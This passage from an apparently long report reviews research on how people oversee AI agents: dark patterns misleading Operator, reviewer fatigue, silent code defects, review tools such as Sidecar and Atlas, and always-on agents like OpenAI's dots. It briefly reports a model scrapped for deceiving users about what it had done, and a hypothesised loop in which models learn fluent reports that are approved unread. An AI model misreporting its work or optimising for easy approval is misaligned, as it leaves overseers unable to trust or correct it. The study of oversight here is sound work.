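Websites can also mislead an agent and the person watching it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. A common example is a pre-ticked box that consents to sharing personal data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings, which they could pause or abandon if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

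Supervision helped people avoid several of the most effective tricks. The share who avoided the harmful default settings rose from 33 percent when people worked alone to 80 percent when they supervised Operator, and for confusingly worded questions it rose from 45 to 82 percent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the rates they report improved in ten, stayed the same in four and got worse in two. Each rate is based on about eleven people, so one person can shift it by about nine percentage points.

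The results are less encouraging for confirmations. Without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In the supervised tasks, people did worst on those five. Only a quarter avoided a page that falsely implied they had to register, compared with 40 percent of people working alone. At least 90 percent avoided each of the 11 patterns that Operator had avoided. Recordings can't fully reproduce a live confirmation, but the comparison suggests that asking a person to decide helps little if that person falls for the trick.

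Participants tended to look only at what the agent was doing. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. One said the agent had picked a product for her and she "did not even see other ones". Thirteen had to guess why it had made its choices. Tang and colleagues want confirmations to include what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which warning signs it found. That would help a shopper who sees only the chosen product, but it would also give her more to read, and the agent can't list a trick it missed.

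People often avoided a trap without recognising it, by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This habit is useful and doesn't require expertise, but it works only while the user has some idea of what the agent should be doing.

### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues think that people gradually lose this ability, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves prompts all day gets tired and looks less closely. Over months, she also loses skill, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Newcomers who start with agents may never acquire that skill.

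They also describe a possible feedback loop in training. Companies often train their models on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, the next model may learn to write more fluent and confident reports, which are even easier to approve without reading.

The evidence for these three claims is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the first, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research about other kinds of automation and on studies of people using AI for tasks such as writing essays. Those results make it plausible that supervising agents erodes skill, but they don't show how fast, or whether practice restores it. The third, the feedback loop, is a hypothesis. The difference between fatigue and lost skill matters because a tired reviewer may need only a break, while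 one who has forgotten how to do the job needs retraining.

Their remedies for fatigue include breaks, rotating people between tasks, and grouping related changes for the user to review together. To preserve skill, they want people to regularly do some of the work without AI. A reviewer could also write down what she expects before she sees the agent's proposal, which makes it harder to simply accept the proposal. Employers could plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. They should also avoid giving the job to people who benefit from approving the work, and avoid judging reviewers by how much work they review.

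Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers in this way is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can become misleading once people's jobs depend on it. Most of their remedies also require an employer. Someone using an agent to book a flight has no colleague to take over after an hour, so she depends on the company that designed the permission prompts.

One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs the user to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures show that users do adapt, by approving more actions automatically and interrupting more often. Nobody has yet established whether this makes them better at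 catching mistakes.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired reviewer has to read those too, and that no display can make up for a shift that is too long. A third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems learn to do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that a system trained on the approval of inattentive users may learn the wrong lesson.

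Anthropic's experiment raises the harder objection that, if a classifier catches 89 percent of dangerous commands and a person adds almost nothing, it may be better to stop asking people about commands than to train them to answer well. Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated checks, but only to supplement human review and only for matters that don't need judgement. Their case for human review is stronger where the right answer depends on what the user wants. Most of the classifier's misses were cases like this, where it recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to.

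### Where a prompt helps

Unlike a log or a summary, a permission prompt appears before the action. It helps most when the action is consequential, the user rarely sees such prompts, and she can judge the answer from what she already knows. A passenger knows whether she wants to fly to Lansing or Los Angeles, but she can't tell whether a shell command will delete her photographs. Requiring her to approve the command gives her no more control over it, and a classifier, a sandbox or a backup protects her better.

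A permission prompt's content matters as much as its timing. Before a flight booking, it should show the date, both airports, the total price and whether the user can cancel. The software should copy these details from the airline's checkout page, not from the model's summary. "Continue with booking?" gives the user nothing to check. Even a good prompt covers only the action awaiting approval. It doesn't show that a cheaper fare existed, as Afar's reporter discovered, or reveal an unnoticed error in a finished report, because the agent didn't need permission for the step that caused the error.

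For important work, Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with its experiment if the reviewer knows the system and has time to look, unlike the testers, who were partway through a long series of prompts. The experiment also affects who should be responsible for a mistake. A passenger's recorded approval of a $767 fare is good evidence that she accepted the price. But if a user approves a dangerous command after fifty harmless ones, the record is much weaker evidence that the user accepted the risk, and the company that designed the prompts should share the responsibility.

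## How people review an agent's finished work, studies of 2026

If users approve almost every permission prompt, a company might drop most of the prompts and have users review the finished work instead. Many programmers already work this way. Their agents edit files in a project folder, and nothing reaches a customer until someone accepts the changes, so there is still time to review them. Agents still need approval before making payments or emailing clients.

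When the work can wait, a reviewer has advantages over someone answering an agent's prompts. She sees the whole result, chooses when to review it, and can test it as well as read it. Five papers from 2026 give some idea of how well people use these advantages and whether a better display helps.

### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. The participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Six called themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Pattie Maes, one of the researchers, had argued for delegating work to agents in her debates with Ben Shneiderman almost thirty years earlier.

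Each task was to produce one function, a small piece of a program that does a single job, such as adding up a member's charges. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it. According to the participants' instructions, these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

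The researchers had decided in advance what the agent would produce:

| Condition | The agent's code | The automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Passed |
| Silent defect | Wrong on a less obvious requirement or an unusual case | Passed |
| Visible defect | Wrong | Failed, with a comment explaining the problem |

Every participant completed each condition once in each of two rounds. After the first round, they saw how well their first three solutions had performed.

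In the billing task, the function was supposed to add up approved charges and subtract refunds, but it had a silent defect that made it ignore refunds. A member who paid $50 and was fully refunded would still have a total of $50. Rerunning the supplied example or writing a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the defect. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

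Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39 percent. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that merged back-to-back classes into one. Because the rate varied so much between tasks, a different set of six defects could have produced a very different overall figure.

### Where the reviews went wrong

Most people who missed a defect had reviewed the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory ones. Dissanayake and colleagues examined participants' messages, test runs and edits to see how far each review got. The table sorts the 43 failures by where the review stopped.

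| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect and did not manage to fix it | 4 |

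Two thirds of the failures came from people who never tested a particular requirement. Telling them to check their work would have done little, because most of them thought they already were. The main difficulty was thinking of the right test, since people who produced evidence of the defect fixed it in 26 of 35 tasks.

An agent that misunderstood what a refund is when writing code may misunderstand it again when asked to check that code. Steven Schwartz's check had the same weakness when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. One participant did better by noticing that the brief required the function to ignore capitalization, but the supplied example didn't test this. The participant tested it, and the function failed.

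The researchers suggest that an interface could state what a passing check establishes and list any untested requirements. This would help with the most common kind of failure, although they have not yet tried it. The interface would also need an accurate list of requirements, which is often unavailable in an office, unlike in an experiment.

The share of silent defects that people fixed also rose with programming skill, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginner and advanced groups were tiny, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's view that people learn to judge a process by running it themselves. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one regular user said her coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

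### Confidence, time and reminders

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 failures they chose 4 or 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for the defects people had fixed and 4.12 for those they had missed, so asking people how sure they were would have been almost no help in finding missed defects.

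Seeing their first-round results barely changed this. Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first, but their average confidence on these tasks stayed above 4. They made extra checks about as often as before, but targeted them better and understood the results better.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, on the task they got right. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, because people who generally rated their checking highly did not check more than others.

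Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect, so the difference is not enough to conclude that reviewers should slow down. The billing task also had the highest success rate and the shortest average time, about six minutes, which suggests that a reviewer who knows what to test can be quick.

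Reviewers who found the defect also spent 62 percent of their time without touching the keyboard, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured effort by keystrokes would have rated them lower. Smart glasses and a watch recorded participants' gaze and heart rate, but neither measure reliably predicted when someone would miss an error.

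A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came directly after a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a single correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. These 11 tasks came from just six people, so a few weak programmers could explain much of the gap. Overall, participants also did about as well before a visible failure as after one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, users of a more reliable agent will be less likely to catch a given defect, because they will see fewer visible failures.

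Professionals reviewing their own product might do better than these participants, who had nothing at stake. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have put more effort into a serious one. The experiment also used short functions with planted errors, whereas a real project has thousands of lines and errors that arise unplanned. On the other hand, four of the six tasks contained a defect, and participants knew that researchers were recording them. Someone who works unobserved with an agent that is right nineteen times out of twenty has less reason to look closely.

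### The shortcuts of experienced developers

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 to find out what people do at work. All but one used agents several times a week, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the interviewees, because developers at other companies were often reluctant to discuss confidential work.

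These developers set limits before the agent started, for example by listing things it must never delete. They planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it in between. The researchers think this was because the developers broke large jobs into small pieces that the agent finished quickly. That may have become harder since the interviews, as people have begun to leave agents running for longer.

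Developers spent most of their effort reviewing the agent's code. One compared it to someone else's handwriting, which takes much longer to read than one's own. Another spent a surprising amount of time changing a font size because she first had to understand code she had not written. Corrections add to the work because an agent asked to fix one thing may change several others, and the developer then has to review everything again.

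One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how the code worked. Others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that they only wanted to demonstrate. Both approaches are reasonable under the rule for chatbot answers that a check is worth doing if it is likely to prevent a large enough loss.

Between these extremes, developers relied on shortcuts that took less time than reading the code. Several judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming that the agent had followed it and that a good plan meant good code. Developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

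The silent defects in the experiment all passed the tests, which shows the problem with relying on tests. The problem is worse if the agent also writes the tests, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests. An agent can also follow a plan faithfully and still make a mistake that the plan was too general to rule out. For example, a research engineer whom Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Atlas* confirmed that the agent had done what the plan required, but later found an error in the code that had affected the result.

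The Microsoft researchers at first disagreed about how to describe these shortcuts. One saw risky behaviour, and another saw people coping with an impossible amount of reading. They settled on calling them imperfect but necessary ways of doing a good enough review. That seems fair to the developers, but nobody counted the errors that got through, so the interviews can't show whether the reviews were good enough.

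### Decisions the user left open

Tests and plans are even less help when the agent has made no mistake. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults, and gives the children's ages because she expects a youth discount. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and returns a price. She checks the price against the aquarium's website and has the agent buy the tickets. At the entrance she learns that she owes a surcharge, because the aquarium charges out-of-state visitors more.

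The price was a correct answer to her question, and she checked it carefully. She didn't think to check where the children lived because she hadn't been told that it affected the price, though one line would have been enough to tell her.

Sidecar, a browser extension, tries to provide such lines while the agent is still working. Before designing it, Pu, Cai and colleagues (*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, 2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents regularly, most of them several times a day. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's displayed reasoning hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media.

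Sidecar sits beside the agent's chat window and lists "decisions worth reviewing". It produces them in several steps:

1. When the user sends a request, the extension starts to collect the conversation, the agent's displayed reasoning, the code as it arrives and, if the agent is making a video, sample frames.
2. Once it has enough material, a small, fast language model looks for choices that the agent has made and the request did not specify.
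3. Each choice appears as a short line of text. If the user clicks on it, it opens into a card with the piece of code, reasoning or video behind it.
4. More lines appear as the wait gets longer and the agent does more. The extension removes those that have gone out of date.

In the researchers' example, a product manager asks for a web application that assigns dishes to the guests at a shared meal. She doesn't say how many dishes there should be, so the agent makes up a formula based on the number of guests. While she waits, Sidecar points this out and shows her the code. It also suggests features she might add and answers questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

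The cards are another case of a model describing what a model did, and the description may be wrong. Sidecar reduces this risk by attaching the evidence. A card that quotes the formula from the code is safer to rely on than one based on displayed reasoning.

Sixteen people from a large technology company then tried Sidecar. Each did two similar tasks, one with Sidecar and one without, for about 15 minutes each. The tasks were either making short videos or building a small web tool. Afterwards they rated both experiences from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings.

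| What participants rated | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the agent's unrequested choices | 5.0 | 6.0 | No |
| Understanding the agent's work during the wait | 4.5 | 5.0 | No |
| Considering options they would otherwise have missed | 4.0 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Making progress during the wait | 2.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | Yes |

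The first row measures the outcome the decision cards were meant to improve, and the improvement was too small to rule out chance. With only 16 participants, the survey could easily have missed a real benefit. The interviews were more encouraging. Six participants described discovering an unwanted decision during the run, and one used a card as grounds for interrupting the agent. Participants may also have judged the tool generously because it was new, which five of them mentioned. The researchers did not plant any unwanted choices, so they couldn't count how many each person overlooked.

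Sidecar kept people's attention on the task. They spent 13 percent of their waiting time away from the agent's page, compared with 35 percent without Sidecar, but they rated the mental demand twice as high. Some of that effort went into the task itself, and some into working out what a suggestion referred to. One participant was still following up one idea when Sidecar offered the next, and felt caught in a loop.

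What was useful also depended on the reader. A designer who did not write code was shown gaps in an algorithm, which she had been happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where it had got the font and spacing. An engineer might have wanted the reverse, so a system that reports unrequested choices also has to work out which ones each user cares about.

### Paths the agent did not take

A decision card shows what the agent chose, but the user still has to imagine what else it could have done and whether that would have changed the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose an agentic path map, which shows the user the alternatives and their outcomes once the agent has finished. For the teacher, it might show the price for residents beside the price for everyone else.

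They tested the idea on data analysis, where the same problem is well known. An analyst has to decide which extreme values to exclude, which other factors to allow for and which statistical model to use. Each choice may have several defensible answers, and different combinations of them can lead to very different conclusions. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. One response is a multiverse analysis, which runs many of the defensible combinations and compares the results.

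The 48 participants stated their belief about a question, saw AI-generated analyses of it, and then stated their belief again. In one condition they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had picked for its extreme result. In the others they saw three or nine analyses.

The researchers measured how far participants deferred to the extreme result with a quantity called weight of advice. The usual formula is:

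**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

Weight of advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. Suppose she first guesses that a training course raises wages by 2 percent, the AI's analysis gives 10 percent, and she settles on 8. Her weight of advice is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. If she also sees analyses that give 3 and 4 percent, she might settle on 4 instead, and her weight of advice for the 10 percent result would be 0.25.

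Participants who saw more than one analysis deferred less to the extreme result, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. Those who saw only one rarely came up with alternatives, and few suggested a specific change to the AI's choices when the researchers asked what they would try next. A complete log of the single analysis would not have shown them any alternatives, because it would have contained only what the agent did.

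Participants reported a higher mental load when they saw several analyses, although a small part of the increase was effort associated with better understanding. Nine analyses added little over three, and participants reported slightly more of this useful effort with three. A small sample may therefore be enough, if someone can choose a fair one.

The experiment establishes only that people treat one defensible answer as more certain than it is. The single analysis was deliberately extreme, so almost any other defensible analysis would have pulled people towards the middle. An agent's one answer will sometimes be in the middle already, and then the alternatives would mainly add reading. The middle of the range also isn't necessarily the truth, and the researchers acknowledge that a multiverse has no single correct conclusion.

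It also started from a set of analytic choices that experts had checked. An agent planning a school trip would have to identify the choices itself, and it might overlook residency as a choice for the same reason that it made the wrong assumption. Working out the alternatives also takes extra computing time, which is short for a ticket price but long for a program that takes an hour to build. For a consequential action such as buying tickets, the agent can only calculate the other outcomes, since it can't buy both sets to see which is right.

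### Finding a decision in a long run

An agent that works overnight may make hundreds of choices. Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who gave agents jobs lasting from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out afterwards what the agent had decided and why. One found by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. Another had to throw out a whole experiment because of one wrong line of code, which they noticed only because they had the expertise to find the result suspicious.

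The Atlas system draws an agent's research run as a tree. The user's research goal is at the root, and each later node is one stage of the agent's work. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, which it put off and which it ruled out, with a recorded reason. The user can click on a result to find the stage that produced it, and can arrange the run's papers, hypotheses and experiments in a table, a timeline or one of several other layouts.

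The researchers compared Atlas with an ordinary workspace that had a chat window and a document viewer. Fourteen people who used AI agents in their research each submitted two questions they wanted to investigate. An agent spent an average of 84 minutes on each question and produced about 170 items, most of them papers it had found. Participants then had 20 minutes to review the results for one question in Atlas and for the other in the ordinary workspace.

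Both versions contained the agent's full account of the run, including the directions it had rejected, but people struggled to find those directions in the ordinary workspace. Participants rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions at 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and all 14 preferred Atlas for this purpose. Eight treated the rejected and postponed directions as a list of things to try next. An available record can still fail the first test in practice if the person who needs it can't find the relevant part in the time she has.

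Atlas also lowered people's rating of their workload, from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale, whereas Sidecar raised mental demand. This is probably because participants in the Atlas study had to review a long run with or without Atlas, and the tree made that easier. Sidecar probably added work because people would otherwise have been waiting or doing something else.

These are ratings, and nobody counted errors. Dissanayake's participants felt almost as sure about the code they got wrong as about the code they got right, so a feeling of understanding is weak evidence that someone would catch a mistake. The agent also generated the reasons on the tree, so they may not explain what it did. Two participants who preferred Atlas did not say it had changed what they would do next in their research.

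Six of the participants went on to use Atlas for about a week. One was deciding whether to report a statistic on how far two people agree when they classify interview material, as a general AI assistant had recommended. In Atlas, an agent went through more than 100 papers and found that only about 15 percent reported the statistic, and the participant decided to leave it out. This gave the participant evidence to weigh against the assistant's advice, but the decision relied on the agent having counted correctly.

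### Asking before the work starts

All these displays are meant to show the user choices the agent has already made for her. The agent could instead ask her first. Some coding agents have a planning mode, in which the agent drafts a plan and the user corrects it before the agent changes anything. An agent can also stop and ask when the request is unclear.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed thought planning together was worth the time because it saved them reviewing and repairing code later. One had learned not to leave a large project entirely to an agent, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and a conflicting one in another part hours later. Similarly, Claude Code's users rejected its plans far more often than its requests to act.

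Planning doesn't remove the need for review. Developers found it hard to tell how much detail an agent needed, and one complained that a high-level plan produced high-level code. The researchers interviewed for Atlas reported that even written plans didn't specify which hypotheses the agent would pursue. Many choices arise only after the work has started. If the agent stops for each one, the user has to stay nearby, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues consider an unreasonable burden for complex tasks.

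An agent's question can also influence the answer. A neuroscientist in the Atlas interviews reported following an agent's first recommendation 80 percent of the time when the agent set out the options with its reasons. This may be sensible delegation to a good adviser, or it may be another form of approval by default.

Whether to ask first or show the choice afterwards depends on what a wrong choice would cost. Suppose, for illustration, that answering a question takes the user one minute, including the interruption, while reading a line about the same choice afterwards takes a tenth of a minute. If the choice was wrong for her and she notices, redoing the work costs 10 minutes. If she doesn't notice, the damage is worth 60 minutes of her time. Let w be the probability that the choice is wrong for her and n the probability that she would notice. Showing it afterwards then costs an average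 of:

**0.1 + w × (10n + 60(1 − n)) minutes**

If the agent's action is irreversible, a wrong choice wastes 60 minutes, even if someone notices it afterward. The table compares the time lost in some cases with the one minute it takes to ask.

| Can she redo it? | Chance the choice is wrong | Chance she notices | Average cost of showing it afterwards | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2% | 40% | 0.9 minutes | Show it afterwards |
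| Yes | 5% | 40% | 2.1 minutes | Ask first |
| Yes | 5% | 90% | 0.85 minutes | Show it afterwards |
| No | 2% | Makes no difference | 1.3 minutes | Ask first |

The 40 percent chance of noticing is close to the rate at which Dissanayake's participants fixed silent defects. The third row shows that a good display could make later review preferable to a question, even for the riskier choice, by raising that rate to 90 percent. In the last row, no display can make later review preferable. Later review can therefore replace many questions about drafts and code, but consequential actions still need approval first.

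The calculation favours questions because it assumes that the user reads them and knows the answer. The designer who had no opinion about algorithms would have gained nothing from a question about one. The agent also has to recognise that it is making a choice before it can ask about it. A person or a second model reviewing the work later can find choices that the agent didn't recognise.

None of these five studies compares the approaches directly. Pu and colleagues compared Sidecar with no added help, Suh and colleagues compared a tree with a chat log, and the path map experiment compared several results with one. Researchers could compare the approaches by planting the same unwanted choice in the same task and presenting it to one group as a question beforehand, to another as a card during the run and to a third as an alternative afterwards. They could then measure how many people caught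 it, how long they took, and whether they still caught it after a month in which the agent had always been right.

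## Agents that act without being asked, 2024 to 2026

The people in those experiments knew what the agent was supposed to do, because they or the researchers had asked for it. In ambient mode, an event starts the work, so nobody writes a request for the particular job. Suppose a bookkeeper emails to ask which account a payment belongs to, and the agent replies. The owner can compare the reply only with the standing instructions she gave at set-up, which may be as general as "handle routine questions about the accounts."

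The owner also isn't waiting for an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot a question looks at the reply when it appears, and that is often the only time anyone checks it. The agent's reply goes to the bookkeeper's inbox and could arrive at any time in the owner's day. The agent may be handling four other emails at the same time, so if the owner does look, she will probably see only part of what it is doing.

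Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts such agents with most network services, where a client makes a request, the service responds, and control goes back to the client. Agents also decide when to act, and Foster thinks that overseeing them therefore involves deciding where to direct one's attention more than giving commands.

Software has run unasked for decades. A backup program starts every night without anyone's approval, and few people worry about it. Foster distinguishes such programs from agents on the grounds that a developer wrote out the backup program's behaviour in advance, whereas an agent works out a course of action from a goal once it is running. Someone can therefore learn what the backup program will do by reading its settings, but an agent's owner still has to look at what the agent did, even after reading its instructions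 carefully.

### The case for working in the background

Harrison Chase, who runs LangChain, did much to popularise the term "ambient agent". In a talk transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, he says such an agent may act on several events at once. His example is an email agent that drafts replies and schedules meetings as messages come in.

Chase favors background agents partly because a person can hold only about one chatbot conversation at a time, but thousands of these agents could work for her simultaneously. Chase also argues that chat users get bored and leave if a reply takes too long, which limits how many tools the agent can call before it answers. An agent that nobody is waiting for can call dozens, make a plan first and review its work afterwards.

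Both advantages make the agent harder to inspect. If a thousand agents each finish one job a day and their owner spends ten seconds checking each job, she will need almost three hours a day, and ten seconds is very little time to check a job with dozens of steps. Chase says a company whose agent gives refunds to customers will still want a person to approve some of them, at least in the beginning.

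He argues for keeping people involved because it improves the results, makes users trust the agent more, and lets the agent learn from their corrections. That learning depends on the user paying attention. If she approves refunds out of habit, the agent may learn that all of them were right.

### The agent inbox

LangChain built a prototype called the agent inbox for agents that run while the user is absent. It lists the points where an agent needs a person's attention, and clicking on one shows the details. The table gives an example of each of Chase's three kinds of message, based on an email assistant like his.

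| Message | Example | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | The agent flags a contract that needs a signature, and does nothing else | Whether the contract matters, and whether the agent failed to flag others |
| Question | The agent asks whether he wants to speak at a conference | Only what he wants |
| Review | The agent shows a draft reply before sending it | Whether the draft answers the email correctly |

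Questions are the easiest messages to answer well, because the user doesn't need to know what the agent has been doing. A review message is a permission prompt that can wait, since LangChain's software saves the agent's state until the user responds. The user can take a day to decide, and can edit the draft as well as accept or refuse it. The extra time removes some of the pressure that made Claude Code's users click through their prompts, although a long list of waiting drafts also creates pressure.

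The user can also go back to an earlier step and correct it. In LangChain's *UX for Agents, Part 2*, Chase imagines someone who sees that an agent went wrong at step 4 of 10. She can type in the correct tool call, tell the agent what was wrong and have it try again, or change its instructions and rerun the work from that point. He describes this as moving the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where she watches and intervenes instead of approving each step. Rerunning restores the agent's state, but it doesn't undo actions such as an email the agent sent at step 7.

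Chase admits in the same post that "agent inbox" is a slightly misleading name, because the inbox is for people to help agents, which he calls "a bit of a chilling thought". This also means that the agent decides what goes into the inbox. Suppose an agent handles 300 events a day and refers 15 to its owner, who takes half a minute to review each. Those seven and a half minutes are well spent, but if the agent mishandles 1 percent of the other 285 events, it makes about three mistakes a day that never reach the inbox.

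The owner could read some of those 285 at random. If she reads 20 a day, her chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, on the first day and about 63 percent over five days. Over a few months she could learn roughly how often the agent makes mistakes, which would help her decide whether to keep it. She would still miss most of the mistakes, including any she could have corrected.

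### Dots and other always-on products

OpenAI had already offered unrequested work on a small scale with Pulse, a feature it released in September 2025. Pulse did research overnight and gave the user a set of short updates in the morning. Each update disappeared at the end of the day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question. Little could go wrong because Pulse only gave the user information.

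Dots, which OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026, can also act. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can use the apps its owner connects. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists making travel arrangements among their tasks, so a dot could run into United's ban on outside agents. Shipper's review of the launch, *Vibe Check* (2026), compares dots with OpenClaw, xAI's Grok Bots and Meta's Muse, which are also agents that keep working over time.

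A message from its owner or an event can start a dot. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) describes one that responds as soon as someone mentions a software bug in the messaging app Slack, and investigates the bug. A dot also looks for useful work when nobody has given it any, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During this research it can only read. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, it can't send messages, change anything in an app, or control the owner's browser or computer.

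This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a dot searches for work without being asked, and OpenAI has made that search the part that can do the least harm. In OpenAI's example, a tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared an invoice and sent it after he approved it.

The tester still had more to check than if he had asked for the invoice himself. Someone who asks for an invoice already knows that the publication owes them money. This one depended on the dot's search, which found no earlier invoice but could have missed one. If he had already billed the publication through an online form that the dot couldn't see, he would have charged it twice. An approval message for work that nobody requested should therefore state what prompted the work and where the agent looked, as well as the amount and the recipient.

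For everything else, a dot follows built-in rules on when to act and when to ask, and its owner can add Custom Rules that allow an action, require approval for it or block it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* reports that when an action could affect the owner's accounts or share information, a separate check called auto-review compares it with the owner's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. The owner always has to do some tasks, such as changing a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes both the check and the rules as ways to leave important decisions to the owner.

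Auto-review is probably harder here than in a coding session. Anthropic's classifier sometimes got wrong what the user had approved, even though its input included what she had just typed. When a dot is answering the bookkeeper, the only evidence of what the user approved may be a rule from last spring.

Dots send their owners messages about progress, questions and decisions. An owner can also open the dot's computer to see what it is doing. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* describes a display that sorts a dot's work into jobs in progress, scheduled and completed. This makes a job easy to find, which many agents don't do. But "completed" means only that the job has ended, so the owner has to read the dot's message to find out whether it got the right answer.

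If she relies on the dot's progress messages, she is trusting the model's account of its work. The day before OpenAI announced Dots, it said it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that executives took care to reassure people that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better behaved.

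The same article summarises a test by the journalist Casey Newton of Platformer. His dot declined an invitation to appear on a radio show because it clashed with his schedule, and answered questions from a bookkeeper. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton was impressed. He could inspect his dot's work at any time, but the radio producer saw only the refusal. If the dot had misread the calendar, the producer would have had no reason to question it, and Newton might never have learned that he had missed the show.

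When a company gives agents to its staff, an administrator can also inspect what the agents do. OpenAI made its workspace agents generally available to organisations in May 2026. An agent's builder can limit what it does in each app, and administrators can view its activity and usage in a console. An employee whose work the agent affects may have to ask an administrator what happened, and the administrator may not know enough about the work to tell whether something went wrong.

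### Apple's summaries of the news

Even a single sentence that nobody asked for can do harm. In late 2024, Apple's iPhones began using a language model to condense several notifications into one. In December, some users saw a notification under the BBC News name that said Luigi Mangione, who had been charged with murdering an American health-insurance executive, had shot himself. Mangione was alive and in custody, and the BBC had reported no such thing. The BBC complained to Apple. In January, another summary said Luke Littler had won the world darts championship when he had not yet played the final.

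Apple first promised an update to make clearer which notifications were summaries. In mid-January 2025 it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of its software. It kept summaries for other apps but put them in italics. News summaries returned with iOS 26 in September 2025, but only for people who turned them on, and with a warning that a summary might change the meaning of a headline.

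The reader could see the BBC's original headlines at any time by tapping the notification, but a small symbol was the only sign that she should. She hadn't asked a question, so she wasn't wondering whether the answer was right. Apple's software had written the sentence, but it appeared under the name of the BBC, which she trusted. This error differs from the invented court cases, in which the lawyers at least knew that the text came from ChatGPT.

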